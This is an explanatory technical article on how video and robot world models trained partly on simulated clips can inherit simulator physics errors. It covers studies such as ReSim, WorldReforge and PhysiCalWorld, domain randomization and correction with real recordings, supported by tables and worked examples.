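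### Video generators on simulated and recorded clips

If training on renders had shaped how video models predict motion, they might do better on simulated scenes than on real ones. *PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video generators on matched pairs of simulated and recorded experiments about an object's centre of mass. Each model received the first frame and a description. The score is the overlap between the object in the generated video and the object in the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

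| Model | Recorded clips | Simulated clips |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 0.019 | 0.152 |
| Sora 2 | 0.164 | 0.077 |
| LTX-Video | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| CogVideoX1.5 5B | 0.014 | 0.071 |
| Pyramid Flow | 0.012 | 0.061 |
| Wan 2.2 14B | 0.136 | 0.184 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 2B | 0.009 | 0.168 |

Every model except Sora 2 scores higher on the simulated clips than on the real ones, six of the seven in all. Mak and colleagues conclude that the models overfit to simple synthetic geometry. But the simulated clips may simply be easier to continue, because they come from a two-dimensional engine and have clean edges and none of the clutter or uneven lighting of a real room.

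Simulated clips may not be easier than recorded ones in every way. GPT-5 answered 70% of the centre-of-mass questions correctly for recorded clips but only 35% for simulated ones, and several other commercial vision-language models showed the same pattern. However, these models were answering questions about the videos, which is a different skill from continuing them.

The overlap scores cannot show that a generator inherited an error, because they measure how far each video is from the correct outcome, not whether it errs toward a simulator's outcome. To test for inheritance, researchers would need a scene in which the engine's result visibly differs from reality, and then check which outcome the generator produces from a photograph. They would also need to know which engine the generator had trained on, which most developers do not disclose.

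### Passing on motion without appearance

Some methods avoid the rendered look by leaving rendered images out of training. *DynaVid* (Jin, Won and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to generate optical flow, a map of how far and in which direction each pixel moves between frames. The synthetic flow used to train this model comes from animated characters performing moves such as breakdancing and from fast camera flights through virtual scenes. A second model, trained only on real footage, turns the flow into video.

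Jin and colleagues also trained a version on ordinary rendered video mixed with real video, but it still reproduced the artificial look. With flow, their model produced natural-looking people in rapid motion.

Flow removes the appearance error but also most of the clues to whether a video is rendered or real. A ball that bounces too high in a simulator produces a flow map much like that of a bouncier real ball. By the mixture formula, a dynamics error should therefore pass more easily through flow than through video that looks rendered. This is also an inference, since Jin and colleagues did not test for wrong physics. Some clues would remain, because the renderer calculates flow exactly, while software has to estimate it for real footage.

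One comparison by Jin and colleagues suggests that synthetic motion can displace natural motion. When they left real flow out of the fine-tuning, the model's Fréchet Video Distance on ordinary scenes rose from 1,126 to 1,886. This score measures how much a set of generated videos differs from a set of real ones, so higher is worse. The team attributes the increase to overfitting to the synthetic motion patterns.

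In *SimForcing*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) pass on motion differently. They first train a robot world model on simulated video, then a second one on real and simulated video. The second model learns to match the changes between neighbouring frames in the first model's predictions, but not the frames themselves. It can also use predicted simulation video as a guide during generation. Wang and colleagues randomly corrupt or omit this guide during training because a model that relies on it too heavily may inherit its errors.

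Their simulated clips show only the robot's own movement, with no objects to touch. Simulators can calculate a robot arm's path from its commands fairly accurately, but they tend to get contact and friction wrong. Leaving contact out of the simulation may therefore protect the model better than any later correction, although the model then has to learn about contact from real video.

*Ambient Diffusion Policy* separates useful from harmful information by noise level. Enough noise hides the difference between two data sources. If all the data lies in a region of diameter D, adding noise of size σ reduces the statistical distance between the sources to at most D/(2σ) times its original value. Wei and colleagues therefore use simulated demonstrations mainly at high noise levels, where a policy learns its overall plan, so that it learns fine movements from the target data. On the planar-pushing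 data from the 2025 study, this method raised the success rate to as much as 93.5%, above the best result from ordinary mixing. Adding the simulated data at the lowest noise levels too brought no benefit, which the team attributes to the different contact dynamics.

For video, how well the method works would depend on the size of the error. A small difference in the height of a bounce disappears under moderate noise, so the real clips could correct it at lower noise levels. A ball that doesn't bounce at all differs from a real one over many frames, and that difference would remain visible under much more noise.

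### Could SimDrop remove a wrong bounce?

SimDrop can only subtract what differs between the reference model's predictions for its two prompts. If every ball in the rendered clips bounces too high, whatever the caption, both predictions may contain the same high bounce. The bounce then cancels out in the middle bracket of the formula, so SimDrop doesn't subtract it.

The developers could mention the bounce in the reference model's captions, but SimDrop would then subtract some of the correct motion along with the error. Zhao and colleagues leave movement out of those captions to preserve it, which also preserves wrong movement. To remove the error alone, the reference model's two predictions would have to differ only in that error. Developers could arrange this with pairs of clips showing the same scene with a wrong and a corrected bounce, but if they had the corrected clips, they could train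 on those directly.

The published tests would not reveal such an error either. For the dance and gymnastics videos, the team instructed raters to check the limbs and torso and to ignore whether the movement looks natural. The confidence score of pose-detection software rose slightly, from 0.779 to 0.791 for gymnastics and from 0.818 to 0.837 for dancing. For spin shots, the team reconstructed the object in 3D from the video and found that its shape stayed more consistent. None of these tests measures gravity, friction or contact force. Nearly two thirds of the rendered clips show stationary objects, and Zhao and colleagues say that their model still lacks an understanding of physical principles.

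The gymnastics videos could provide a simple physics test. While a person is in the air during a backflip, their centre of mass should accelerate downwards at 9.81 m/s². The pose-detection software could estimate the path of the centre of mass, using the person's height as the scale. Researchers could then compare the measured acceleration in the rendered clips, the original model's videos, and the mixed model's videos with and without SimDrop. If the acceleration in the mixed model's videos moved towards that in the rendered clips and stayed there with SimDrop on, SimDrop would have removed the look of the simulation but kept its physics.

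## Crashes and failed grasps learned from simulation

Real clips rarely show crashes or failed grasps, so they do little to keep a world model from learning a simulator's mistakes about them. ReSim, a driving world model from 2025, was trained on reckless driving from a simulator. WorldReforge, a training method from November 2026, trains robot world models on simulated failed grasps. Both teams report better predictions, but neither measured how cars or objects move in real failures.

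### Reckless driving from CARLA

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on about 4 million web clips of driving, 85,000 clips from NAVSIM (real drives recorded with the car's exact path) and 88,000 clips from CARLA, a driving simulator. In about half of the CARLA clips, a competent automated driver stays in control. In the rest, it hands over after one second to a program that swerves, forces a lane change, or disables the brakes and accelerates into the car ahead. These reckless clips make up about 1% of the total.

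This recipe also adds a sampling error. The danger always starts with the car carrying the camera, and nothing makes another driver run a red light or pull out without looking.

The model first trains on web video alone, then on all three sources together. It receives nine frames of video and the path the car will take, and generates the next four seconds. The team hides the path in half of the NAVSIM clips so that the model also learns to predict ordinary driving without it. They never hide the path in CARLA clips, partly to keep reckless behaviour out of the predictions the model makes without a path. The path thus works somewhat like the "rendered" tag in the dance experiments.

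However, when a user asks what would happen if a car swerved off a real street, the request combines a scene like those in the real recordings with a path like those in CARLA. Hardly any training clips have both, so the mixture formula isn't useful here and the network has to extrapolate. It presumably takes the look of the street from the real recordings and the consequences of the swerve from CARLA.

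The team adds a second loss to the usual diffusion loss, to make the model learn motion:

L_dyn = Σ_j Σ_i (1/s)·‖(d_{i+j} − d_i) − (x_{i+j} − x_i)‖²

Here x_i is a frame of the compressed clip, d_i is the model's version of it, j runs from 1 to 4 frames, and s is the typical size of the change. The loss is small when the prediction changes between frames as the clip does, which for a CARLA clip means that the predicted cars move as CARLA's cars do.

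A separate network scores the driving in each predicted video. It was trained only on CARLA clips and learned from CARLA's penalties for collisions, traffic light violations, leaving the road and driving too slowly. If simulated crashes lack some feature of real ones, both the predictions and the scores may miss it.

### What the ReSim tests measured

On 540 real drives from the Waymo dataset, software estimated the car's path from the generated video and compared it with the requested path. The average error was 0.86 when training included the CARLA clips and 1.18 when it didn't. Vista, an earlier driving world model, had an error of 1.89, and the real footage had an error of 0.58 because the software is imperfect. The simulated clips improved predictions of ordinary driving. But leaving out CARLA also removes its careful driving and about half of all clips with an exact path, so the improvement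 may come from having more labelled examples rather than from the reckless driving.

The team asked 15 people to compare three models' videos of dangerous paths, 40 times each. ReSim received the most votes for realism and for following the path. The participants judged by eye, without a recording of a real outcome.

The team also used ReSim to choose between two driving programs in 300 NAVSIM scenes where one program succeeds and the other fails. Alone, the programs scored 47.7 and 47.2 out of 100. Choosing with ReSim raised the score to 74.1, compared with 69.7 for a version trained without CARLA and 94.2 for always choosing the better program. NAVSIM uses the recorded traffic to calculate whether a path would have led to a collision, so these scenes contain no filmed crashes to compare with the predictions.

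Yang, Chitta and colleagues report no comparison between the dangerous events ReSim predicts and real ones. Their results show that the model follows dangerous paths more convincingly. It must do this to predict a crash, but the predicted crash could still be wrong.

### Failed grasps from WorldReforge

In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered successful simulated grasps by shifting the gripper, rotating it or changing when it closes. Some altered grasps pushed the object, tipped it over or let it slip out of the fingers, though many still worked. The resulting dataset, Reforge, has 62,125 simulated trajectories with 96 objects, and 13,577 of those trajectories involve a failure. The team trained on 25,600 short segments, 45% of them from failures.

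ReSim mixes real and simulated clips in the same training stage, whereas WorldReforge takes already trained models and trains them further on simulation alone. Any information these models retain about real objects must therefore come from their earlier training. They predict about one second of video from one image and a series of robot movements.

WorldReforge adds two training signals to the ordinary loss. One concentrates on the area around the object:

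L_IA = Σ M·(ẑ₀ − z₀)² / Σ M

where z₀ is the compressed clip, ẑ₀ is the model's estimate of it, and M marks the object and its surroundings. An object that fills 2% of the picture contributes only about 2% of the terms in the ordinary loss. Dividing by the marked area gives it a loss of its own that doesn't shrink with its size. The other signal uses up to 16 points on the object's surface. The simulator records where each point goes, and training pushes the network's internal features to locate the same point in later frames.

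Both signals draw the model closer to the simulator's version of contact, which the engines tested in *GAUGE* often handled badly. But the signals added little to the effect of the clips. For Cosmos3 Nano, the average error in the object's position fell from 9.07 to 6.81 pixels with the ordinary loss and to 6.51 with the extra signals.

The next table compares models before and after the full method. The object error comes from simulated clips. The other columns show pixel-by-pixel similarity on real clips, in decibels, where higher is better. DROID is a large collection of real robot recordings, and the team filmed the real failures with ten kinds of object. The two models marked with an asterisk had a quarter as much training.

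| Model | Object error (pixels) | DROID (dB) | Real failures (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First frame repeated | 9.38 | 17.61 | 19.86 |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 9.07 → 6.51 | 20.38 → 21.42 | 20.80 → 21.48 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.60 → 7.12 | 17.09 → 18.40 | 19.19 → 21.25 |
| DreamDojo | 9.57 → 11.62 | 17.27 → 17.03 | 19.41 → 19.42 |
| Cosmos3 Edge* | 8.40 → 7.52 | 19.49 → 20.17 | 20.47 → 20.39 |
| Cosmos3 Super* | 8.63 → 7.06 | 20.82 → 21.70 | 20.91 → 21.48 |

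Before this training, no model predicted the objects' motion much better than a still picture would. Most did afterwards, but DreamDojo's predictions of the objects' motion got worse, although its predictions of the gripper improved. Cosmos3 Nano's error fell by 35% on objects that were not in the additional training.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues also measured how well the models predict the effects of a robot's movements, which is close to measuring a causal belief. They took 100 pairs of simulated runs that start from the same image and continue with different robot movements, then compared the difference between the two predicted videos with the difference between the two simulated ones. The untrained Cosmos3 Nano had an error of 7.35, worse than the 6.06 for predicting no difference at all. WorldReforge reduced the error to 4.17.

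### How much carries over to real failures

For Cosmos3 Nano, the gains on real video correspond to roughly 21% less squared pixel error on DROID and 14% less on the real failures. But most of the pixels show the background or the robot. In simulation, the same training cut the gripper's position error from 5.87 to 2.12 pixels, so a better-placed arm could explain much of the gain on real video. The team did not measure how the objects moved in the real recordings. On DROID, the model also improved more on successful attempts (1.34 dB) than on failed ones (0.92 dB).

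A smaller experiment separates the effect of training on failures from that of training on simulation in general. The team trained Cosmos3 Nano on four sets of 1,536 segments. One set contained only successful holding. In each of the other three, failures replaced half of those segments. The gripper touched the object while partly closed in one set and while open in another, and the third set mixed both kinds of failure. The first three number columns give the object error in pixels.

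| Training set | Closed-gripper failures | Open-gripper failures | Successful holding | Real failures (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding only | 12.78 | 7.21 | 7.09 | 21.23 |
| Holding and closed | 10.48 | 6.27 | 7.33 | 21.37 |
| Holding and open | 11.82 | 6.71 | 7.16 | 21.20 |
| Holding and both | 11.22 | 6.49 | 7.59 | 21.24 |

The model learns from failed contact how an object responds when the gripper pushes or knocks it, and from successful holding that a firmly held object stays in the hand. Training on holding alone gives the lowest error for holding and the highest for both kinds of failure. Part of this trade-off may arise because every training set with failures has half as many examples of holding as the holding-only set.

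The last column shows less benefit from simulated failures. Training on simulated holding clips alone raised the score on real failure videos from 20.80 to 21.23 dB, and replacing half of those clips with failures changed it by between −0.03 and +0.14 dB. Most of the improvement on real failures came from simulated training without any failures. The failures clearly helped in simulation, but there is only weak evidence that their physics carried over to real objects.

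### Events known only from simulation

When every example of an event comes from a simulator, nothing in the training data can correct the simulator's errors about it. Even millions of ordinary recordings may not help. Suppose a simulator gives tyres a friction coefficient of 0.9 on a road where the true value is 0.7. A car travelling at 15 metres per second has a stopping distance of v²/(2μg), which is 12.7 metres in the simulator and 16.4 metres in reality. If a pedestrian is 14 metres ahead, the simulated car stops in time, but the real one hits the pedestrian at about 20 kilometres per hour.

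Everyday driving doesn't reveal this mistake. A driver who brakes gently at 3 m/s² stays far below the tyres' limit, so the video looks the same whether that limit is 6.9 or 8.8 m/s². Only emergency braking would show the difference, and the recordings lack it. The usual quality scores wouldn't reveal the mistake either. ReSim achieved a Fréchet Video Distance of 50.4 on the nuScenes driving dataset, against 89.4 for Vista, but this score compares videos of ordinary driving.

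Predictions about crashes and failed grasps matter most for safety. A planner that consults a world model before braking or swerving needs accurate predictions of what happens near the vehicle's limits. Simulator errors in these cases can also make the model too optimistic, even though developers added the simulated failures to prevent that. If a simulator's gripper holds objects too firmly, some grasps that would slip in reality succeed in the simulator, and the model learns to predict success.

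For some events, the shortage of real examples is a matter of choice, because real footage exists or can be made. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, uses 6,194 crash clips from an archive of real accident videos. Many driving datasets lack collisions of this kind. The archive does not record the cars' paths, so the team estimated them from the footage. Robot teams can produce failed grasps on purpose, as the WorldReforge team did 300 times for its tests.

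### Models that predict success too often

Simulated failures are useful in training because, without them, a model trained on safe driving and successful grasps tends to predict that dangerous or clumsy actions will turn out well. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this "optimism bias" and define it as the rate at which a model predicts success for actions that should fail. They found it across the 12 model configurations they tested. One likely cause is the training data, which *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes as heavily biased toward successes.

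Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, explain how such data lets a model ignore the action. Suppose that the data contains only one action, π(x), for each situation x. For any predictor f(x, a), there is a simpler one,

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

that ignores the action and fits the data equally well. If every mug in the data ends up in the robot's hand, a model can learn that mugs end up in hands. The proof doesn't show that real networks do this, but it shows that the data doesn't prevent it.

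The team tested a robot world model on a real arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down. They altered successful movements and confirmed on the arm that the altered versions failed. After further training on successes alone, the model's predictions for 27 of 30 failed attempts looked more like the successful outcome than the failed one. When the training included 90 real failures, this fell to 10 of 30. Human raters, who saw half of these attempts, judged none of the predictions from the model trained with failures to be successes, compared with 8 of 15 from a model that had only adapted to the scene.

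*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* makes the comparison that ReSim lacks, though it did not test ReSim. The team gave each model a frame from half a second before a real crash and the path the car then took. Vista predicted a collision in 9 of 100 scenes and GEM, another driving world model, in 12. In many of the other videos, the car left the requested path or the gap to the other vehicle never closed, and sometimes the other vehicle vanished. A model trained on both real crashes and routine driving predicted 86 of the 100 collisions. It had the advantage of training on clips from the same archive as the test scenes, and its training loss also gave extra weight to other road users.

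An imperfect simulator can still help a model trained on successes. If an action fails 30% of the time and the model predicts almost no failures, any estimate between zero and 60% is closer to the truth. The model can learn that the action is dangerous even if the simulator gets the details of the crash or slip wrong.

But more accurate estimates can still lead to worse choices. Suppose action A fails 30% of the time and action B 10%, but a simulator-trained model predicts 12% for A and 18% for B. Both estimates are closer to the truth than a prediction of zero, yet an agent that trusts them will always choose A, the worse action. If the model predicted zero for both, the agent would have no reason to prefer either and would choose B about half the time.

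### The measurement that would decide

To find out whether simulated failures help in a given application, developers need real situations in which some of the candidate actions succeed and others fail. They should compare two models that differ only in whether their training included the simulated failures. The important results are the miss rate m (the share of real failures that the model predicts as successes) and the false alarm rate f (the share of real successes that it predicts as failures). If a share r of real situations ends in failure, the average cost of the model's mistakes is

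r·m·C_miss + (1 − r)·f·C_alarm

where C_miss is the cost of a missed failure and C_alarm the cost of a false alarm. The simulated failures are worth including if they lower this sum.

In the crash experiment, Vista missed 91% of the crashes and predicted a collision in 2% of 50 uneventful clips from the same archive. The model trained on real crashes missed 14% but gave false alarms in 8%. If one situation in 10,000 is about to end in a crash, the second model is better when a missed crash is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. A collision may well be that much worse than needless braking. However, the false alarm rates come from only one and four clips, so the threshold is very uncertain. A model trained on simulated crashes would also have different rates, which nobody seems to have measured.

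Counting only missed failures can be misleading, because a model that always predicts failure never misses one. On one set of simulated robot tasks, Xu, Hu and colleagues found that a model rated 2.5% of failed attempts as likely successes but rated 99.4% of successful attempts as failures. Developers also have to run the altered actions instead of assuming that they fail. In another simulated task set, 1,196 of 1,680 altered attempts still succeeded.

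Testing against real situations matters as much as the formula used to measure error. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced the average error in robots' predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, partly by removing imaginary successful grasps. But it took the correct answers from a simulator, so copying a mistake in that simulator's physics would not count as an error.

Researchers could test ReSim on the 100 accident scenes and the uneventful clips, using one version of the model trained with CARLA's reckless driving and one trained without it. They could count collisions, compare the time of impact and the cars' movements with the recordings, and check whether the errors lean towards what CARLA would have produced. For WorldReforge, they could track the objects in the real failure videos, as the team already does in generated ones, and add videos of real successes to measure false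 alarms.

When an event is too dangerous to stage and too rare to find on film, developers can test a model only on the moments before it. The Wisconsin team drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart, with a safety operator who braked in time, and used two world models to decide whether to brake or keep going. Once the dummy had started to cross, the model trained on real crashes selected braking at every decision point, while Vista did so at 30% of them. Before the crossing, Vista never selected braking unnecessarily, while the other model did so 10% of the time. Such a test can show whether a model predicts that a collision is coming, but not whether it correctly predicts what happens in the collision.

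## Varying the simulated physics during training

A developer who simulates emergency braking has to give the tyres a friction coefficient, often without knowing the right value for a real road. Instead of choosing one value, the developer can simulate many. In domain randomization, software draws the simulator's settings ξ from a chosen distribution p(ξ) before each clip, and the model trains on clips from all the draws. Training then minimizes

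E_{ξ ~ p(ξ)} E_{clip ~ sim(ξ)} [ L(model, clip) ]

where L is the ordinary training loss. The settings in ξ can include friction, mass and gravity as well as colours, lights and camera positions. If the range is wide enough, reality may look to the model like one more variation.

### From random textures to a Rubik's Cube

*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea of varying the simulator to Jakobi, who proposed it in 1997 to make robot controllers more robust. He suggested fully randomizing the parts of the simulator that had no basis in reality and slightly randomizing the rest.

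Tobin, Fong and colleagues introduced the modern version of this technique in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image, using only simulated pictures. The lights, camera position and clutter varied from picture to picture, and each surface had a random plain colour, gradient or checkerboard. The pictures looked nothing like a real room, but the network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average. A robot using the network picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials. Accuracy dropped significantly when the training pictures used fewer than 1,000 different textures.

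This experiment addressed only appearance errors. The network had to find objects but did not have to predict their motion, so Tobin and colleagues did not need to vary the physics. Later that year, *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) applied the method to the parameters that determine how simulated objects move. One motive was that policies trained in a single simulator often exploit its quirks and learn movements that are impossible in reality.

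OpenAI combined both approaches to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained the hand's policy and vision network entirely in simulation, using the MuJoCo engine to compute the motion. Existing software calculated which faces to turn, so the hand only had to carry out the moves. The team varied friction, gravity, the size and mass of the cube, and the appearance of the scene. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s².

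The software chose these ranges automatically. Each physical setting started at a single value based on measurements of the real robot. The software widened a range when the policy performed well at its edge and narrowed it when the policy performed badly there. On the simpler task of turning a block, a policy trained this way averaged 13.3 successes in a row on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for a policy trained for about as long with manually chosen ranges.

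The best policy completed a full scramble of the cube, which is as hard as solving it, in 2 of 10 trials, and at least half of the scramble in 6. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the cameras measured the angles too, instead of the sensors, the hand never completed the scramble and got halfway in 2 trials.

Randomization was essential for the vision network. It cut the average error in the cube's orientation on real images from 129 degrees to 7.8, while the error on simulated images rose from 4 degrees to 6.5. But accurate modelling still mattered. The simulated fingers bent differently from the real ones, because the two outer joints of a real finger don't move in equal proportion. The team added a tendon and pulleys to each simulated finger, which significantly improved the policy's performance.

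### Averaging over settings or inferring one

Randomization can have two different effects on a world model. The model may learn to predict an average over all the settings, or it may learn to infer the current setting from what it has seen and predict accordingly. Both follow from the same formula:

p(future | past, action) = ∫ p(future | past, action, ξ) · p(ξ | past) dξ

The last factor is the probability of each setting given the past frames. If those frames contain no information about the setting, this factor equals the training distribution p(ξ), and the model averages over the settings. If they identify the setting, the factor concentrates on one value.

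Take the block that slides across a table at 2 metres per second and stops after v²/(2μg). It stops after 1.02 metres if the friction μ is 0.2, and after 0.34 metres if it is 0.6. Suppose a developer draws friction evenly between these values, and the model sees only the block's position and speed. Under a squared error, the best single prediction is the average distance:

(1/0.4) ∫ v²/(2μg) dμ = 0.204 · ln(3)/0.4 = 0.56 metres, with μ running from 0.2 to 0.6

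On a real table with a friction of 0.3, the block slides 0.68 metres, so this prediction is 12 centimetres short. Randomization still helps if the developer would otherwise guess badly, since a model trained only at a friction of 0.5 would predict 0.41 metres. But a model trained only at 0.3 would be exactly right, so randomization reduces accuracy when the developer already knows the correct value.

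The choice of range matters, as it does with the distances in the PISA clips. If friction varies from 0.2 to 1.0 instead, the average distance falls to 0.41 metres, and the prediction for the real table is 27 centimetres too short.

A diffusion model that learned the original distribution correctly would produce videos with stopping distances from 0.34 to 1.02 metres, rather than always showing the average. For the table with a friction of 0.3, three quarters of the videos would show the block stopping too early. A tester who judged single clips by eye would find nothing wrong, because each distance would be correct for some table.

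To avoid this error, the model needs frames that reveal the friction. A sliding block decelerates at μg, so in the second tenth of a second it travels 2.9 centimetres less than in the first if the friction coefficient is 0.3, 2.0 centimetres less if it is 0.2, and 5.9 centimetres less if it is 0.6. A model given these frames could work out the friction and predict 0.68 metres. A developer can also give the model the setting directly, as Hu and colleagues did by writing the gravity into their captions, but a user often doesn't know the value for a real scene.

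Akkaya and colleagues found signs of inference in their policy, which has a memory of earlier steps. In simulation, the hand's first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds, and later flips eventually took about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through, the next flip took longer again. They also trained a small network to predict the cube's properties from the memory. It predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with more than 80% accuracy, but whether it was heavier or lighter with only 50 to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. At the start of a trial, accuracy was near chance for every property, so the information came from handling the cube.

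### Calibrating a world model with a short interaction

Luo, He and colleagues built this kind of inference into a world model in *PhysiCalWorld* (October 2026). They argue that a model without enough information about a scene's physics may fall back on the average of its training data. An opaque bottle, for example, looks the same full or empty but responds differently to a push. Their method lets a robot try a few actions first and uses a recording of the result to adjust all later predictions.

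The base model, DINO-WM, compresses each frame into a set of numbers z and predicts the next set from recent frames and actions. PhysiCalWorld adds a second network, g, that reads the whole interaction clip and summarizes it in one short list of numbers, the "physics descriptor". With a for the action and f for the predictor, the training loss is

‖ f(z_t, a_t, g(clip)) − z_{t+1} ‖²

The clip and the frames the model has to predict come from different episodes with the same physical settings. The two episodes can differ in their starting positions and actions, so the clip can mainly reveal the physics they share. Both networks learn from the prediction error alone, without labels for mass or friction. At test time the robot records one clip, the software computes the descriptor once, and the model's weights stay the same.

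Luo and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments:

- Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block whose centre of mass varies.
- Reacher, a two-jointed arm with varying resistance in its joints.
- BeerPong, in which a ball has to bounce off a table into a cup, and the table absorbs varying amounts of energy.
- FetchSlide, in which an arm strikes a puck whose mass, friction and air drag all vary.

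Training used 135 combinations of settings per environment, and testing used 15 new ones. The table shows how many of the 75 tasks a planner solved with each version of the model.

| Version of DINO-WM | Push-T | Reacher | BeerPong | FetchSlide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40 | 39 | 33 | 20 |
| Longer history | 41 | 42 | 38 | 18 |
| Full interaction clip as input | 44 | 46 | 62 | 41 |
| Physics descriptor | 47 | 46 | 60 | 42 |
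| Settings estimated from the clip | 43 | 52 | 58 | 52 |
| True settings as input | 45 | 65 | 65 | 50 |

The descriptor nearly doubled the number of solved tasks in BeerPong and more than doubled it in FetchSlide. The gains in the other two environments, seven tasks each, could be due to chance. Predictions improved more consistently. The overlap between the ball's predicted and true positions in BeerPong rose from 27.7% to 46.3%, and overlap also increased in the other three environments. A different base model, LeWM, also improved in all four.

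Giving the model a longer history barely helped. One likely reason is that the test predictions start from a single frame, so the longer history soon contains mostly the model's own predictions. Those cannot reveal the real settings. The full clip worked about as well for planning as the descriptor, but it slowed every prediction because the model had to process all the clip's frames each time.

In Reacher, the planner solved 65 tasks when the model received the true settings and 46 when it received the descriptor, so the descriptor did not capture everything relevant. But the model with the true settings did much worse when the resistance of one joint was outside the training range. The descriptor worked better there, perhaps because it describes how the arm moves instead of giving the model an unfamiliar number.

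The descriptor also varies systematically with the physics. Blocks with nearby centres of mass have similar descriptors, while those with distant centres of mass have descriptors that point in roughly opposite directions. In the terms introduced earlier, the model's causal beliefs adjust to the scene.

The method needs a clip in which contact reveals the physics, since friction can't be inferred from a recording of an untouched puck. It also assumes that the physics stays constant after the clip. Training requires episodes grouped by their physical settings, which is easy in a simulator but difficult with video from the internet. All the tests were simulated, so they show that the model can identify a setting of a familiar simulator, but they don't show whether it can adapt to a real table that behaves unlike every simulated one.

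### The cost of preparing for everything

In *World Translation* (July 2026), Yao, Chang and Chen criticized domain randomization for making policies robust at the expense of performance. They tested this on a Go2, a four-legged robot, with a ball rolling freely in a box on its back. They took a policy trained without randomization and trained it further in simulation with random body mass, friction and motor strength. On the real robot, the average error in turning speed rose from 0.25 to 0.33 radians per second. The robot also swayed more but used less power, 22 watts instead of 28. They interpret this as overly cautious movement.

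One would expect this from a policy that cannot infer the settings and must find one way of walking that works for all of them. The result is weak evidence against randomization in general, though, because it comes from one robot, one task and one choice of ranges. Changing the body mass also does a poor job of reproducing the effect of a ball that rolls around. In OpenAI's experiments, wider ranges improved performance on the real hand, perhaps because the policy's memory allowed it to adapt.

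Yao and colleagues propose an alternative that uses 20 minutes of real recordings. One network summarizes what happened in a simulated step, a second translates this summary into its real-world equivalent, and a third computes the corrected outcome. A policy trained on the corrected steps had an error of 0.18 radians per second. The randomized policy received no real data, so the comparison is uneven.

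Their work also identifies a limit of inference. A robot without cameras cannot tell from its past movements that its next step will land on a loose block. In a simulated test with the rolling ball, a model that relied on past observations had a prediction error of 0.298, compared with 0.148 for World Translation. But World Translation starts from the simulator's result for the same step, which already reflects the ball's position. A world model that has to predict the step in advance does not have that result. If past observations don't reveal the relevant property, the model can at best predict the full range of outcomes.

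### Errors that every draw shares

Random settings can't correct a mistake that the engine makes at every setting. Suppose that the error in one simulated clip is

error(ξ) = r(ξ) + b

where r depends on the settings and b is the same for all of them. If the ranges are well centred, the r terms cancel on average. The average error is then b, however many clips the developer adds. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) describes randomized environments as noisy samples of one existing simulator, which explains why they share its errors.

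In the earlier example, the simulated ball fell 1/30 too far in half a second at 60 steps per second. If a developer varies gravity evenly within 10% of 9.81 m/s², the apparent gravity in these clips still averages 10.14 m/s². Varying the time step doesn't remove the error either, because the ball falls too far at every step length.

A model that infers the physics settings can hide part of such an error. It might match a real half-second fall to simulated clips with gravity set to 9.49 m/s², because the extra 1/30 in distance raises the apparent value to 9.81. But over a quarter of a second the extra distance is 1/15, so the same setting produces an apparent gravity of 10.13, which is too high for the shorter fall.

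Mechanisms missing from the simulator cause larger errors. Suppose a real ball keeps 80% of its speed when it lands after a half-metre drop, but only 70% after a two-metre drop. An engine with a fixed restitution of 0.8 matches the first bounce, but its ball rebounds to 1.28 metres after the higher drop, while the real ball reaches 0.98 metres. No fixed value fits both bounces, so sampling restitution from a wider range during training doesn't solve the problem.

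Developers can add the missing mechanisms. Akkaya and colleagues wrote their own models of delayed commands and of play in the motors, then randomized those too. For effects they could not identify, they used random neural networks to disturb the simulation. The robot hand could still turn the cube while wearing a rubber glove, which it had never encountered in training, although the team did not measure how well it did so. Such disturbances may make a policy more robust, but a world model trained on them doesn't learn how a rubber glove behaves.

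Another partial remedy is to train in several physics engines. *PolySim* (2025), a system for training humanoid robots, is based on the premise that policies inevitably inherit the bias of the simulator they train in. It trains one policy in several simulators at once, which varies the engines' underlying assumptions as well as their settings.

Using several engines works best when they err in different directions, because any errors they share will remain. In the *GAUGE* pendulum test, Genesis added energy while Isaac Sim and Newton lost it, so the three averaged a loss of only 0.5%. But in the Newton's cradle test, Isaac Sim and Newton both lost most of the momentum, so their average would still be a loss of more than three quarters.

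### Correcting the model with real recordings

Real data can correct errors that every simulator shares, and a model that already works in simulation may need little real data. In *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025) keep a simulation-trained world model unchanged and train a small network to correct its predictions. They call the corrected model ReDRAW.

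The model compresses each image into 256 variables with four possible values each, and gives every value a score for the next time step. The small network δ adds a correction to these scores:

p_real(next state) = softmax( f(state, action) + δ(state, action) )

Here f is the frozen model, somewhat simplified, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose one variable represents whether a wheel grips or slips, and the simulation-trained model gives slipping a probability of 20%. If the correction adds 2.8 to the score for slipping, it multiplies the odds by about 16, from 1:4 to about 4:1, which raises the probability to about 80%. Where the correction is zero, the prediction does not change.

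Lanier and colleagues tested this on a small wheeled robot that follows a lane using its camera. Its simulator was a 3D reconstruction of the real track with only roughly accurate driving physics. They trained the correction on about 17 minutes of human driving and then trained a new policy inside the corrected model. Without the correction, the robot completed laps but strayed far from the centre of the lane, whereas the new policy kept it close to the centre. When the researchers reversed the robot's controls, only the policy from ReDRAW completed any laps.

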